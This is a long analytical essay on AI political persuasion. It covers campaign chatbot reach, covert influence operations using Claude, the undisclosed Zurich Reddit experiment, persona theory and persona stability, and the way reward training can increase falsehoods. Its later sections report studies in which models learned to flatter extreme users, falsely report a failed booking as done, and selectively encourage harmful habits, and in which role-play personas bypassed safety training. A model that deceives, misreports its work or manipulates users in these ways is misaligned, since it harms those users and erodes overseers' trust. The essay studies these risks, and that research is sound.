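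The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where most of Luettgau's team worked, concludes in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". That is a fair conclusion about people who look up facts with an ordinary assistant, but it may not hold for every assistant or user. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports that searching through a chatbot can produce less relevant news and widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

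## How AI persuasion reaches voters outside the laboratory

A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot without being paid, and anyone the chatbot persuades has to stay persuaded until they vote. The campaign loses people at each step, so a large effect in an experiment can become a very small one in an election.

### From conversations to votes

The number of votes a campaign's chatbot wins is roughly a product:

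votes won = voters contacted × share who engage × share of those who switch × share of switches that last × share that survive opposing messages

Suppose a campaign texts a million people in a state where three million will vote.

| Step | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | – | 1,000,000 |
| Have a conversation | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| Switch to the campaign's candidate | 10% | 1,200 |
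| Still prefer that candidate on election day | One third | 400 |
| Resist the other side's messages | Half | 200 |

The engagement rate is close to the one reported in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, where the Democratic firm Vector Political says that over 3 million texts led to over 35,000 conversations. The 10% is roughly the share of non-supporters who switched in the Canadian and Polish experiments, which is generous here because some people who reply will already support the candidate. The one-third figure is the estimate from the American experiment after about six weeks, and the one-half figure is a guess.

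An experimenter who surveyed these 12,000 people right after their conversations would find that 10% had switched. The lasting change amounts to 0.02% of everyone who received a text. If all 200 voters came from the rival, the gap between the candidates would move by 400 votes, or about 0.013 percentage points.

This may overstate the losses. The Americans in the follow-up had just been through six weeks of a presidential campaign, so the third of the effect that remained already reflected some exposure to opposing messages. But leaving out the last step only doubles the result to 400 votes.

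Engagement is the tightest limit. Even if each of the 12,000 conversations permanently won a vote from the rival, the gap would move by 0.8 points. A more persuasive model could exceed that only by talking to more people.

The formula also leaves out people who resent receiving a text. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) quotes a woman in Cleveland who sometimes gets five political texts a day and feels "super, super annoyed". If one in 4,000 of the 988,000 people who didn't engage turned against the candidate, the campaign would lose 247 votes, more than it had won.

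### What a persuaded voter costs

In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated the costs of this chain. They ran two survey experiments with just over 10,400 people in total, comparing chatbots with the videos that campaigns already use.

In the first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. It made no detectable difference whether the chatbot claimed to be a human or an AI. In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no consistent advantage over real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage.

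The participants had to watch the video, and the researchers told them to pay attention. To adjust for this, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers chose the lowest, which cut the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05. At $50 per thousand showings, the cost of persuading one voter is

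$0.05 per showing ÷ 0.0005 voters persuaded per showing = $100

They tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. Two used advertisements through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

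The comparison is lopsided, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. They cut the video's effect to 1% of what they had measured but left the chatbot's at 100%. If the video kept 14% of its effect, the median expert's figure, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost between $340 and $530. A chatbot probably loses less of its effect than a video, because people have to look at the screen to hold a conversation. Still, the costs depend so heavily on the discount that they don't show which method is cheaper.

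The evidence on exposure is firmer because the researchers counted how many people took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they sent at least two messages. Prolific is easier to recruit from but has only about 110,000 active users in the US. Conversations with all of them would win an estimated 5,500 votes.

Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would win 57,000 votes, and that a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people would win 21,000. The rates are almost the same, at 0.04 and 0.05 votes per hundred people reached. Low engagement cancels nearly all of the advantage the researchers gave the chatbot by not discounting its effect. They warn that their Meta figure may be too high, since people tend to respond more to a university than to other senders.

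Newer models have changed one part of this comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people and seven models released in 2025. On tuition for undocumented immigrants, four of these models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for the models and about 5.9 for the video. The video's figure comes from the 2025 research, adjusted for differences between the participants, because a technical fault left the video blank in the new experiment.

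These experiments also complicate the finding that models persuade best when told to argue with facts. Overall, that prompt worked no better than simply telling the models to persuade. It seemed to help Claude slightly, but it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

The participants again could not choose whether to be exposed. An effect one and a half times as large would raise the 200 votes in the example to 300. To win 2,000 votes with the original effect, the campaign would need ten times as many people to reply.

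### Campaign chatbots in 2026

American campaigns are now testing how many people reply to their chatbots. The midterm elections take place in November 2026, so campaigns can so far report only how they use chatbots and how often voters answer, not any effect on the result. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work in Republican politics and at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seem to be "still very much in the experimental stage".

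A campaign gives a vendor its website, speeches and press releases, and the vendor sets up a language model to answer voters using that material. According to a Republican strategist quoted by KERA News, a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one vendor, says it worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July had reached about half of its 2026 target of 100.

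Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that his team sent 23,000 texts and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the chatbot. Vendors also quote higher figures, but these often measure something other than conversations. Vector Political's Marty Santalucia told KERA News that 5–10% of people respond to texts, but he also said that 2.5 million texts had produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Some responses may just be requests to stop.

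Santalucia says that 10–20% of the people who reply continue for at least an hour, much longer than the conversations in the experiments. His firm trains its chatbots to listen at length, as deep canvassers do, though that technique did worse than a basic prompt in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

But listening is useful to a campaign even if nobody changes their mind. Convos gives each voter a score from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), and the campaign receives the score along with the full conversation. It can then stop contacting firm opponents and remind its supporters to vote. Parsi instead used the scores to phone people who strongly disagreed with him. A chatbot may affect an election by helping a campaign decide where to direct its effort, which the formula above does not capture.

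The largest documented example comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) gives the group's own figures of more than 1.1 million people texted and more than 10,000 replies, a rate of about 0.9%. The conversations took place in less than three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026).

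Taylor won easily, but that is not evidence that the chatbot worked. The figures count replies, not votes, and 10,000 conversations are very unlikely to have decided such a lopsided race. To measure the chatbot's effect, Defend Our Courts could have withheld texts from a random part of its list and surveyed both groups after the election. Public records would also show whether the texted group voted at a higher rate, though not for whom.

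Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that its assistant, unlike chatbots such as ChatGPT, relies only on data from Defend Our Courts. This may prevent some errors, but CBS News reports that campaign chatbots run on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT, and such a model can still misstate the material it receives. A voter who asks about a court election will also get only the information that one side chose to supply.

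Andrew Missey, Convos's other co-founder, says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people are more willing to talk when they know they are texting with an AI, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. This fits a 2025 result from Chen and colleagues, in which a chatbot that admitted to being an AI was just as persuasive, though their participants had already agreed to take part. If both findings hold up, a campaign loses little by disclosing that its chatbot is an AI.

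Texting itself may be the bigger obstacle. Apple now lets people filter campaign texts out of their main inbox. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". Campaigns may move to other channels. A Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) expects AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them.

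### Covert operations

Groups that hide their identity can place messages where people already read, so they don't need anyone to agree to a conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used the company's Claude models and that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One operation targeted people in Malaysia. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) reports that the operators used Claude to build profiles of all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data, electoral data and millions of voter records. Their platform managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X and put them through a "warm-up" period to make them look authentic before using them. Anthropic traced the platform to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it, but did not say who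 had paid for the Malaysian work or connect that work to a particular election.

The operation had much of the equipment of the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. The number of people it influenced is unknown. Its customers could order artificial views, in one case a million, so hardly any real people might have seen a post with a high view count. The operators' own software supplied the engagement figures, which Anthropic could not verify.

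Another operation shows that making content easier to produce does not necessarily bring it a larger audience. *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* (Shivam, 2026) describes about 70 fake local news websites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, using invented journalists' names and adapting the same story for different political audiences. The network also ran about 70 matching accounts on X and over 250 more to post comments. Most articles attracted little engagement from real readers, and Anthropic found no evidence that the content had spread far beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

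AI did most of the writing, translating and formatting, but the operators still had to attract readers. This supports the view that distribution limits such campaigns more than production does. However, Anthropic can describe only operations it has detected, and it selected these cases because they were notable or new. An operation that spreads its content through real users and avoids obvious fake accounts might reach more people and be harder to find.

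### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion by using AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know they were talking to AI or taking part in an experiment.

The accounts invented identities to suit the argument. One claimed to be a male rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their earlier posts.

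On this forum, users award a "delta" to comments that change their view. In an unpublished draft, the researchers claimed that their AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

The research team told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had finished, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team started personalising its arguments without consulting the committee again. In its instructions to the model, the team said that the users had given informed consent. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

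The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the test unrealistic. That is true of many experiments on deception, but it does not entitle researchers to run them on strangers. Anyone who discussed a real sexual assault with a supposed fellow victim was revealing it to a machine being used to win an argument.

The results are also weak evidence. The researchers compared their AI comments with ordinary human comments, without randomly assigning users to hear from a person or a machine. The comments could have differed in speed, length or choice of discussion, and any of these might have affected how often they earned a delta. A delta does not show how far an opinion moved or whether the change lasted. The users were unusual because they had come to the forum to have their views challenged. Because the accounts lied about their experiences, a high success rate might owe more to false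 life stories than to AI argument. No independent reviewers have assessed the full data in a published paper.

The experiment shows that a small team could run persuasive AI accounts in a moderated forum for months before anyone exposed them. The accounts didn't have to recruit an audience, because people on the forum were already asking for replies.

### Why sceptics expect small effects

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that fears about generative AI and elections overlook how hard mass persuasion has always been. People have limited attention and already see more political material than they can read. Much of what they do read comes from sources they know. If a campaign produces a hundred times as many messages, voters won't spend a hundred times as long reading them. The fake news network, for example, had 8,913 articles but few readers.

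The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more generally in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are fairly good at deciding whom to trust and tend to reject claims that conflict with what they already believe, which is why most propaganda and advertising changes few minds. The chatbot experiments partly contradict him, because the models shifted the views of people who had started out opposed, and participants were poor at noticing false claims. But those people were talking to a chatbot that the researchers had provided. Mercier's argument may apply better to an unexpected text from a stranger, which most people ignore.

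Evidence from advertising also supports low expectations. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), they report that an advertisement changed the share of people intending to vote for a candidate by about 0.7 percentage points on average. The effects were small regardless of who made or watched the advertisement.

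The videos that Chen and colleagues tested moved people much further than that, but they were about single policies. In the Harris-Trump race, each chatbot moved preferences by only about 1.5 points, so a chatbot that is more persuasive than a video about tuition fees may do little better than an advertisement in a presidential race.

### When a small effect could matter

Some elections are extremely close. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The campaign in the example would have changed the margin by 400 votes, almost enough to change that result. But a campaign can't know in advance which election will be that close, and its opponents may be running their own chatbot.

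Conversations held the day before the vote could also have a larger effect, because hardly any of it would have faded. The example's 200 votes would then become 600. Deseret News quotes Carroll as saying that anyone Convos has texted can message the same number again at any time during the campaign, so a voter might return with a question on the last evening.

Repeated conversations are the strongest reason to doubt forecasts based on a single one. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points and a third of any shift remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the total after each would be 10 points, then 13.3, then 14.4, approaching

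10 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 15 points

If a voter had a conversation every week and the effect faded at the same rate, about 76% of it would remain by the next conversation, and the total would approach 42 points. That is implausibly high, because it assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first. The chatbot might run out of new arguments, or the voter might grow tired of it. But people might also become easier to persuade as they come to trust a familiar system, as Chen and colleagues expect.

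General assistants don't have the problem of getting voters to engage, because people choose to open them and use them repeatedly. If 13% of the example's three million voters asked one about the election, the share that Luettgau and colleagues estimate did so in Britain in 2024, that would be 390,000 people. If a slanted assistant switched 1% of them, and the same losses followed, it would win 650 votes. That is more than three times as many as the texting campaign, even though each conversation would be a tenth as effective. On these assumptions, the owner of a popular assistant could influence an election more than a campaign with a much more persuasive chatbot could.

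## How persona-based systems work

If a popular assistant can influence more voters than a campaign's chatbot, the character it speaks as matters. Under the proposal for a safer system, a chatbot that discusses politics would speak as a recognisable person with known views. Its behaviour would come mainly from human writing, and its developers would make little use of scores that reward results, such as how far it moves people's opinions.

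Such a system might still persuade many people, but the hope is that they could recognise and judge its methods, as they can with a human advocate.

### The case for a persona

Part of the case for persona-based systems is that developers can't reliably score honesty in a political conversation, so they can't simply reward it. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, an essay from the AI safety research group Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests an indirect route. It treats a persona as a set of traits that tend to occur together in human writing. A model that adopts the character of a scrupulous person may therefore behave scrupulously even in situations it wasn't trained for.

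Users also know what to expect from a familiar character. Suppose a chatbot speaks as Henry George, a nineteenth-century American economist who wanted to tax the value of land. Users who know who George was will expect him to argue against landowners and can look for the other side. They get no such warning from a slanted assistant that appears neutral.

Human-like faults should also be easier to find. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) expect dangerous behaviour in AI assistants to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Human writing contains many examples of these traits, and auditors can use those examples to work out what to look for inside a model.

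Finally, a developer who doesn't reward persuasion avoids side effects such as the extra false claims that appeared when researchers selected replies for persuasiveness.

This last argument would also hold for a system with no persona. The others depend on the theory that the character a language model plays largely determines what it does.

### Simulated characters

An early statement of the theory is "Simulators", an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2022 under the name Janus. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed it further in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023).

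A base model continues a text one word at a time. It predicts which words are likely to come next, and software picks one of them. The model can therefore write both the landlord's and the tenant's side of a debate about rents without holding either view.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser because it does not settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having chosen an object. If the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object, the model may name a different one that fits the earlier answers equally well.

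A brief description of a political persona leaves some of its positions open. "A plain-speaking conservative" could describe someone who opposes rent caps on principle or someone who wants them for pensioners, and the model may produce either. Once the model has taken a position, its later replies tend to stay consistent with that position.

This account also helps with the question of whether a chatbot can give a false figure in good faith. Shanahan and colleagues describe three ways in which a model can produce a falsehood, and suggest how to tell them apart:

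| What the model is doing | What a tester would see |
|---|---|
| Making things up | The answer changes each time the model generates it again |
| Playing an honest character, with wrong information | The answer stays much the same |
| Playing a deceptive character | The answer may stay the same for one listener but change with what the listener knows |

Their example of deception is a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. It lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An auditor could test a campaign's chatbot the same way by posing as a tenant in one conversation and a landlord in another.

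Shanahan and colleagues' paper deals with base models. They say it is unclear how well the idea of role play applies to models trained with reinforcement learning, as nearly all commercial chatbots have been.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extend the theory to finished assistants. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character.

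The theory predicts that training a model to give a particular response will make it more like the sort of character who would give it, and so change its behaviour in other situations too.

One version of the theory treats training as evidence about who the character is. Suppose a model initially treats its political persona as nine times more likely to be a careful advocate than a careless one. Its developer then trains it on a reply that contains an invented statistic, which a careful advocate would write 1% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. The new odds that the persona is careful are

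9 × (1% ÷ 10%) = 0.9 to 1

The model is now slightly more likely to act like the careless advocate, who may also misquote opponents and ignore objections. Real training works through many small adjustments, and Marks and colleagues think this version of the theory is too strong. But it shows why training on one narrow behavior might change a model's behavior more broadly.

When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to express a wish to harm people. After training on old-fashioned bird names, a model stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The bird names had apparently shifted the model's whole character to the nineteenth century.

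The effect of training also depends on context. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not become broadly harmful. In the example, if the prompt had asked for an invented statistic as a classroom exercise, a careful advocate would have been as likely as a careless one to supply it, and the odds would have stayed at 9 to 1.

Researchers also found evidence in the internal activity of GPT-4o after harmful training. By strengthening or weakening one pattern of activity, they could increase or reduce the model's misbehaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. The harmful training seems to have drawn on a type of character that the model had already learned.

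### Where the theory may fail

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does. In one of their tests, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, the coin landed on the probability problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

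The model was writing the user's words, so simulating the Assistant can't by itself explain the result. Post-training apparently spread the Assistant's preferences to text that wasn't the Assistant's. That is harmless here, but it means that a developer who examines only a model's main character will miss some of what training changed.

Reinforcement learning raises a larger doubt about the theory, because it can train a neural network to pursue a goal effectively without giving it a persona. Networks trained this way alone, with no human games to imitate, have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give language models more opportunity to develop goals that don't come from a persona, but they did not find the theory any less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

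A more sceptical commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay argues that models which see the results of their own actions during extensive reinforcement learning necessarily stop being pure simulators and develop a central character. If he is right, the theory best describes models trained with little reinforcement learning. Developers would then have a reason to combine a persona with less reinforcement learning, but the theory would be a poorer guide to the heavily trained models that most people use.

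### How rewards could get around a persona

Rewards could also defeat the purpose of a persona without changing any of the characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to select a character that each particular user finds engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of the characters wanted to.

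A model rewarded for changing political opinions could do the same. It might speak to one voter as a blunt builder and to another as a worried nurse, with each character sincerely giving its own reasons for a rent cap. An auditor who questioned each character separately would find nothing wrong, because the manipulation would be in how the system chose which character spoke to which voter.

An operator can get this result without any training by using a reward model to choose among the George chatbot's replies, even if every reply is something George would say. A campaign could also test 50 historical characters on voters and keep the one that persuades the most people.

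A system with a persona can therefore still be heavily optimised. For the proposal to work, its limits on reward must cover how an operator selects replies and characters, as well as how a developer trains the model.

### Four ways to build a persona

If a city is voting on a rent cap and a user asks the George chatbot whether to support it, the chatbot's answer depends on how its developers built the persona.

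The simplest method is a system prompt that tells the model to answer as Henry George. The prompt leaves the model unchanged, so the answers draw on whatever the model learned about George in pretraining. An answer might open with an attack on land speculators and end with the balanced list of pros and cons that an ordinary assistant would give. The operator can rewrite the prompt in a minute. Users can change the character too, because the conversation gradually adds to the original description or overrides it, as Shanahan and colleagues point out.

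A developer can also connect the model to George's writings. Software finds passages related to the question and gives them to the model along with the user's message. The chatbot can then quote George, and the user can check the quotation. But George never saw this city's proposal, so the model still has to infer what he would have thought of it. Whoever chooses the documents also has a lot of control over the answer. A collection limited to his attacks on landlords would produce a more one-sided version of George than his complete works.

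Supervised fine-tuning on answers in George's voice changes the model itself, so the voice no longer depends on a prompt. If the persona selection model is right, the examples teach character as well as style, so answers that sneer at landlords could produce a character who sneers at anyone who disagrees with him. Training on descriptions can also teach a character. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so.

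Character training starts from a description of someone's values and trains the model to act on them in many different situations. For George, the description would cover his views on land and how he handles a doubtful statistic or a user who disagrees with him. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants its models to have, as partly an attempt to create a new type of character that post-training can then bring out. This method gives a developer the most control over how the persona behaves on unexpected topics. It can also involve a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model is scored on how closely it follows the description, so building a character carefully may conflict with the aim of using less reinforcement learning.

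### How stable personas are

A persona is useful as a safeguard only if it lasts through a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied how firmly three open models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) keep to their default character.

They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. In all three models, the main difference between characters was how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The researchers then defined a direction that they call the Assistant Axis:

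Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations when playing other characters

A reply's position along this axis shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

Lu and colleagues had the models talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns, in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

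How far the models moved from the assistant persona seemed to depend on the type of message as well as its subject. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Practical questions and clearly defined tasks kept the models close to the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away. The researchers did not test political conversations, but on this evidence a chatbot might stay closer to the assistant persona when a voter asks for average rents than when the voter describes being evicted.

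Drift can make a model less safe. The researchers gave a model a character to play and then asked it a harmful question. The further the model had moved from the assistant, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The character also made a difference. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This offers the proposal some support, since a model can leave its default character without becoming dangerous if the new character is good.

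A bad persona can undo much of a model's safety training. When prompts assigned a character likely to help with a harmful request, the models tested gave harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% without those prompts.

Lu and colleagues reduced these failures with a method they call activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant. At each step, it changes the model's activations *h* according to the formula

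new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*p* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the direction of the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, *p* is the model's current position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it has drifted to 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula moves it back up by 2. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on ability tests.

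This method pulls a model back towards the ordinary assistant, so a developer who applied it unchanged to the George chatbot might suppress George too. The developer would need a similar measure of how George-like the model is. Lu and colleagues measured only the distance from the assistant, so their results do not show how long a model can stay in a different character, or whether that character's political opinions shift during that time.

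### Whether a persona makes a model more persuasive

People tend to be more easily persuaded by someone who seems similar to them, so a model might win over more Republicans by writing as a Republican. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,955 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats.

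Participants read short messages for or against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote some with no persona and others with the language and beliefs of a committed Democrat or Republican. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more persuasive a persona from the reader's own party was.

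| Persona from the reader's own party, compared with | Messages for the claims | Messages against the claims |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.2 | −1.3 |
| A persona from the other party | 1.7 | 0.6 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, except on two individual issues. A persona from the reader's own party did better than one from the other party by 4.3 points when arguing that elections are rigged, and by 3.7 points when arguing against vaccine mandates. But it was not clearly better than a message with no persona on either issue.

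The experiment tested whether borrowing a party's language and arguments makes a message more persuasive, so it doesn't show that personas in general have no effect. The researchers told GPT-4 not to reveal which party it was imitating, because earlier work had found that party labels are persuasive in themselves. Participants identified the persona's party only 46% of the time. The proposal depends on a character whom people recognise and who can answer them over a whole conversation, but the experiment used messages of about 190 words, which couldn't respond to the reader.

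Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the personas. Earlier research had found that training on human feedback can reduce the varied opinions of a group such as Republicans to its most common view, which could make a persona sound like a stereotype. If so, a model with less of this training might play a partisan more convincingly and be more persuasive. Combining personas with less of this training, as proposed to make political chatbots safer, could therefore make them more influential.

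### What a political persona changes

Even a very short persona prompt can change how a model responds to political material. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues asked six open models to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to endorse each of 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine. The prompt described the model as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. Half of the tweets used a persuasion technique such as name-calling, a slogan or an appeal to fear.

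| Persona | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with them |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In tests by Antelmi and colleagues, models with no party to represent tended not to endorse manipulative tweets, but the right-leaning persona removed this tendency entirely. The pattern was weaker for passages from news articles, and it may partly reflect which side the tweets favoured. The scores also measure stated endorsement, which might differ from what a model would write. Still, the prompts differed by only a word or two, so a developer who has tested how an assistant responds to propaganda should test it again after giving it a political persona.

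Models can keep up such personas across many topics. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave four small models eight political personas, each with an ideology, style and tone. The models replied in character to 180 discussions from r/changemyview, the forum where the Zurich researchers ran their undisclosed experiment, but Olejnik did not post the replies. Another model rated how well each of the 11,520 replies fitted its persona, and the typical score was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. None of the models refused. The choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model did.

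The personas became more extreme when they answered an opponent. When far-left and far-right personas responded to the original post, 42% to 64% of their replies, depending on the model, contained strongly worded ideological content. The share rose to between 69% and 85% when they responded to a counter-argument. Rebuttals are naturally more forceful, which may explain part of the increase. But in a real conversation, the harsher replies would go to people who disagreed with the persona.

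Olejnik did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone. A version of one of the four models that wrote the replies rated them, and no person checked its scores. The replies were supposed to be only about 300 characters long, and no exchange went beyond a single rebuttal, so the experiment can't show whether a persona would last through a long argument.

A persona's temperament strongly affected how often it produced extreme content, even when its ideology stayed the same. In reply to a counter-argument, an aggressive and sarcastic far-right persona produced extreme content 94% to 97% of the time, while an empathetic and analytical far-right persona did so 37% to 67% of the time. Designers can therefore influence how a political persona treats opponents without changing its ideology.

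## Whether less reinforcement learning makes a model a safer persuader

The proposal for safer systems also calls for less reinforcement learning, because rewarding a model for winning people over can undo the fair-minded persona a developer gave it. Such a reward makes the model more likely to use any method that works, including falsehood and flattery, even if nobody asked for them. A model that only imitates human writing should stay closer to what people have written.

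The argument for less reinforcement learning is that imitation reproduces a bad method of persuasion about as often as it appears in the examples, while a reward can make a rare method common. Imitation alone would still not make a model honest, because people have written a great deal of propaganda.

### How a reward makes rare behaviour common

A common form of reinforcement learning raises a model's score but penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as. If this training reaches its ideal end point, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

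original probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Here *e* is about 2.718, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β gives the score more influence.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about a rent cap. Before training, 90% of its replies are accurate and score 1 for persuasion, and 10% contain an invented statistic and score 2.

| Training for persuasion | Replies with the invented statistic |
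|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Weak (β = 1) | 23% |
| Strong (β = 0.25) | 86% |

The result depends on the invented statistic being more persuasive than the truth. If both kinds of reply scored the same, the share would stay at 10%. Inaccurate claims were associated with more persuasion in the simulated Old Bailey trials, but not in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A reward can also increase falsehoods indirectly, by favouring long lists of claims that include some wrong ones.

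### Learning to manipulate from user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from its users by training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Over several rounds, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

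In one setting, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and after training it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The team also ran a test in a therapy-like setting where only 2% of users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful habits. The model learned to identify those users from clues in their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's. A political chatbot trained on voters' reactions might likewise mislead only the voters who respond well to being misled, and an audit that averaged over all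 users could miss the problem.

The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show how common such people are. But Williams and colleagues cite research in which models trained on human ratings learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, can spread beyond the original task. Harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others, as the persona selection model would predict.

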